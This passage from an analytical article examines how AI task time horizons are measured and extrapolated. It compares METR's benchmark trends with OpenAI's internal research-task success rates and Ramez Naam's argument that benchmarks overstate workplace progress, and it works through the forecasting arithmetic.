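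A stricter test would be to freeze the old success curves and use them to predict how older systems do on the new tasks. METR's published curve for Opus 4.6, which has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon roughly a tenth as long, predicts 33 percent success on 40-hour tasks and 17 percent on month-long ones. A curve with Barry's shared-slope estimate of 8.4 hours for the 50 percent horizon, and an 80 percent horizon a fifth as long, predicts 21 and 7 percent. With about 50 independent 40-hour tasks, the difference between 33 and 21 percent would be roughly two standard errors. The result would also help choose between success curves that agree on shorter tasks.

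### Work that needs judgement

METR also included tasks whose results a program can't easily check. In one, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, AI systems were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

AI systems are improving at this work too. On evaluation design, METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But these ratings are ordered categories with no known distance between them. The change could be equivalent to one doubling of the time horizon or to five, so it gives no slope to extrapolate. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

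The trends could plausibly differ because reinforcement learning is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined and may take months to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that AI systems did worse on the open-ended tasks and said that much more work is needed. The same limit applies to METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Time horizons in other domains

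METR had already examined in July 2025 how far its trend extends beyond software, by estimating doubling times on nine benchmarks in several domains. It found that time horizons grew exponentially at similar rates but were at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were up to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap that would mean a delay of two years at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

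Comparing levels this way makes sense only if longer tasks are harder, which was hardly true of METR's video-understanding tasks. This may be because a person has to watch an hour of video to answer a question about a single moment in it. Similarly, METR doesn't consider searching for a detail in a ten-million-word text to be a long task in the relevant sense.

When task length hardly predicts success, a small change in the success rate can move the fitted horizon a lot. In METR's formula, raising success from 45 to 55 percent at a given length multiplies the horizon by e^(0.4/β), where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. That is a factor of 1.6 when β is 0.86, a typical value for software tasks, and a factor of 55 when β is 0.1. An analyst could therefore find a very short doubling time on a video benchmark after scores had risen by only a few points.

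### OpenAI's results on its own research

Data from inside AI companies avoid some of these problems because the tasks are real. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November update with the same title gives success rates by task length.

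| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A success means the agent completed the task on its own. OpenAI describes both the success rates and the human times as estimates, whereas METR scores attempts with programs and times people on most of its tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that an agent's work can look complete but contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

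Success also varied widely with the kind of work:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished AI systems | 25% |

The overall rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers hand over. Shifting a tenth of all tasks from the last row to the first would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, even if the agents did not improve. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed what they delegate as the systems improved. The figures overstate progress if staff learned to pick suitable tasks, and understate it if they began delegating more ambitious ones.

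OpenAI's four success rates are enough for a rough estimate of the time horizon. The calculation below assumes that every task in a range takes the range's geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and fits a logistic success curve for each month. One version gives each month its own slope, and the other uses the same slope for both months.

| Success curves | Success level | March | October | Doubling time |
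|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own slope each month | 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| Own slope each month | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Same slope | 50% | 37 minutes | 150 minutes | 3.5 months |
| Same slope | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With the same slope, the curves are within 1.5 percentage points of all four rates, a small error for such estimates. Yet the doubling time for the 80 percent horizon is 3.5 months in one version and 19 months in the other. The first is close to METR's new figure, and the second would mean that reliable AI work on long research tasks is many years away. The 80 percent horizons are extrapolations below OpenAI's two-hour minimum, so success rates on tasks of less than an hour would show which curve is closer.

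Both versions are compatible with the claim about a research intern. They predict 13 to 17 percent success on tasks that take three eight-hour days, so the AI should complete some tasks of that length, though not most.

### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts built on benchmarks are wrong about both the present level of AI capability and the pace of progress. He puts the 80 percent horizon for work inside the companies at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

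He compares these with benchmark horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. The benchmark estimates are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, or about six and nine hours. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

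Other critics had predicted a gap between benchmarks and real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges. METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely limit resources, and seldom penalize mistakes. METR has found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That goes too far if workplace horizons grow about as fast as benchmark horizons, because the benchmark would still help predict when workplace horizons will reach a given length.

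Part of the gap comes from whose time the researchers measured. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the project, a two-hour task at OpenAI would take a contractor 10 to 36 hours. Naam accepts that METR and *AI 2027* anticipated such a difference, but he cites an estimate of up to tenfold, which would leave about a threefold gap at OpenAI. An 18-fold difference, the top of METR's range, would leave a gap of less than twofold.

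The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also an extrapolation, because nobody measured the six- and nine-hour horizons. The highest 80 percent horizon that METR had measured on TH1.1 was Mythos's 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. Newer AI systems would probably score higher.

Measuring at 80 percent success also makes the horizon more sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15 percent of the tasks are impossible because of missing information or broken tools, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. With the shared slope from the calculation above, the 80 percent horizon shrinks by a factor of five, and the 50 percent horizon by only about a third. A fit that doesn't account for the impossible tasks can also make growth look too slow, because success on short tasks stops rising while success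 on long ones keeps rising. Naam's adjustment should remove some of this effect, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions.

Changes in what people delegate could also hide growth. In METR's trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers declined to submit work that they expected AI to accelerate, so METR thinks the true effect was probably larger than the measured one. OpenAI's figures come from ordinary work rather than a trial, but they also depend on what people choose to submit.

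These replies weaken Naam's argument about growth more than his estimate of what agents can do now. For the length of a typical research task that an agent at OpenAI can reliably finish today, his 16 minutes is a better starting point than nine hours. But his evidence for slower growth covers four months at one company, which is about the length of a single doubling on METR's trend. The four published rates in the table above are compatible with almost any pace at the 80 percent level, from METR's down to a near standstill. Naam's own estimate deserves more weight than a calculation from those four numbers, because he has the full monthly series.

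OpenAI's broader measure shows no sign of a slowdown. TechRadar reports that the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's index since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb, those rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months. However, the two indices use different benchmarks, and both measure the kind of performance that Naam considers a poor guide to real work.

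### A fixed gap or a widening one

The two parts of Naam's argument affect a forecast differently. A fixed gap acts like an error in the starting horizon. If the benchmark horizon is k times the workplace one and both double every D months, every forecast date moves D·log₂(k) months later. With k at 33 and D at 3.6, the delay is about 18 months.

If the workplace horizon doubles every D_w months instead, the delay is

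n(D_w − D) + D_w·log₂(k)

where n is the number of doublings left on the benchmark. Each further doubling of the threshold adds D_w − D months to the delay. The table starts from 80 percent horizons of 8.8 hours on the benchmark and 16 minutes at work. The last three columns show the delay for different workplace doubling times.

| Threshold | Months until the benchmark horizon reaches it | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 5 months | Delay at 19 months |
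|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 8 | 18 months | 28 months | 11 years |
| 167 hours | 15 | 18 months | 31 months | 13 years |
| 2,000 hours | 28 | 18 months | 36 months | 18 years |

If both horizons grow at the same rate, a forecaster can correct for the gap by adding a year and a half to every date. If the workplace horizon grows more slowly, no single correction works, and the error is largest for the distant thresholds that matter most in forecasts of automated research. Measuring the gap again after a year should show which case applies. It would still be a factor of 33 if both horizons double every 3.6 months, but about 63 if the workplace horizon doubles every 5 months, and more than 200 if it doubles every 19.
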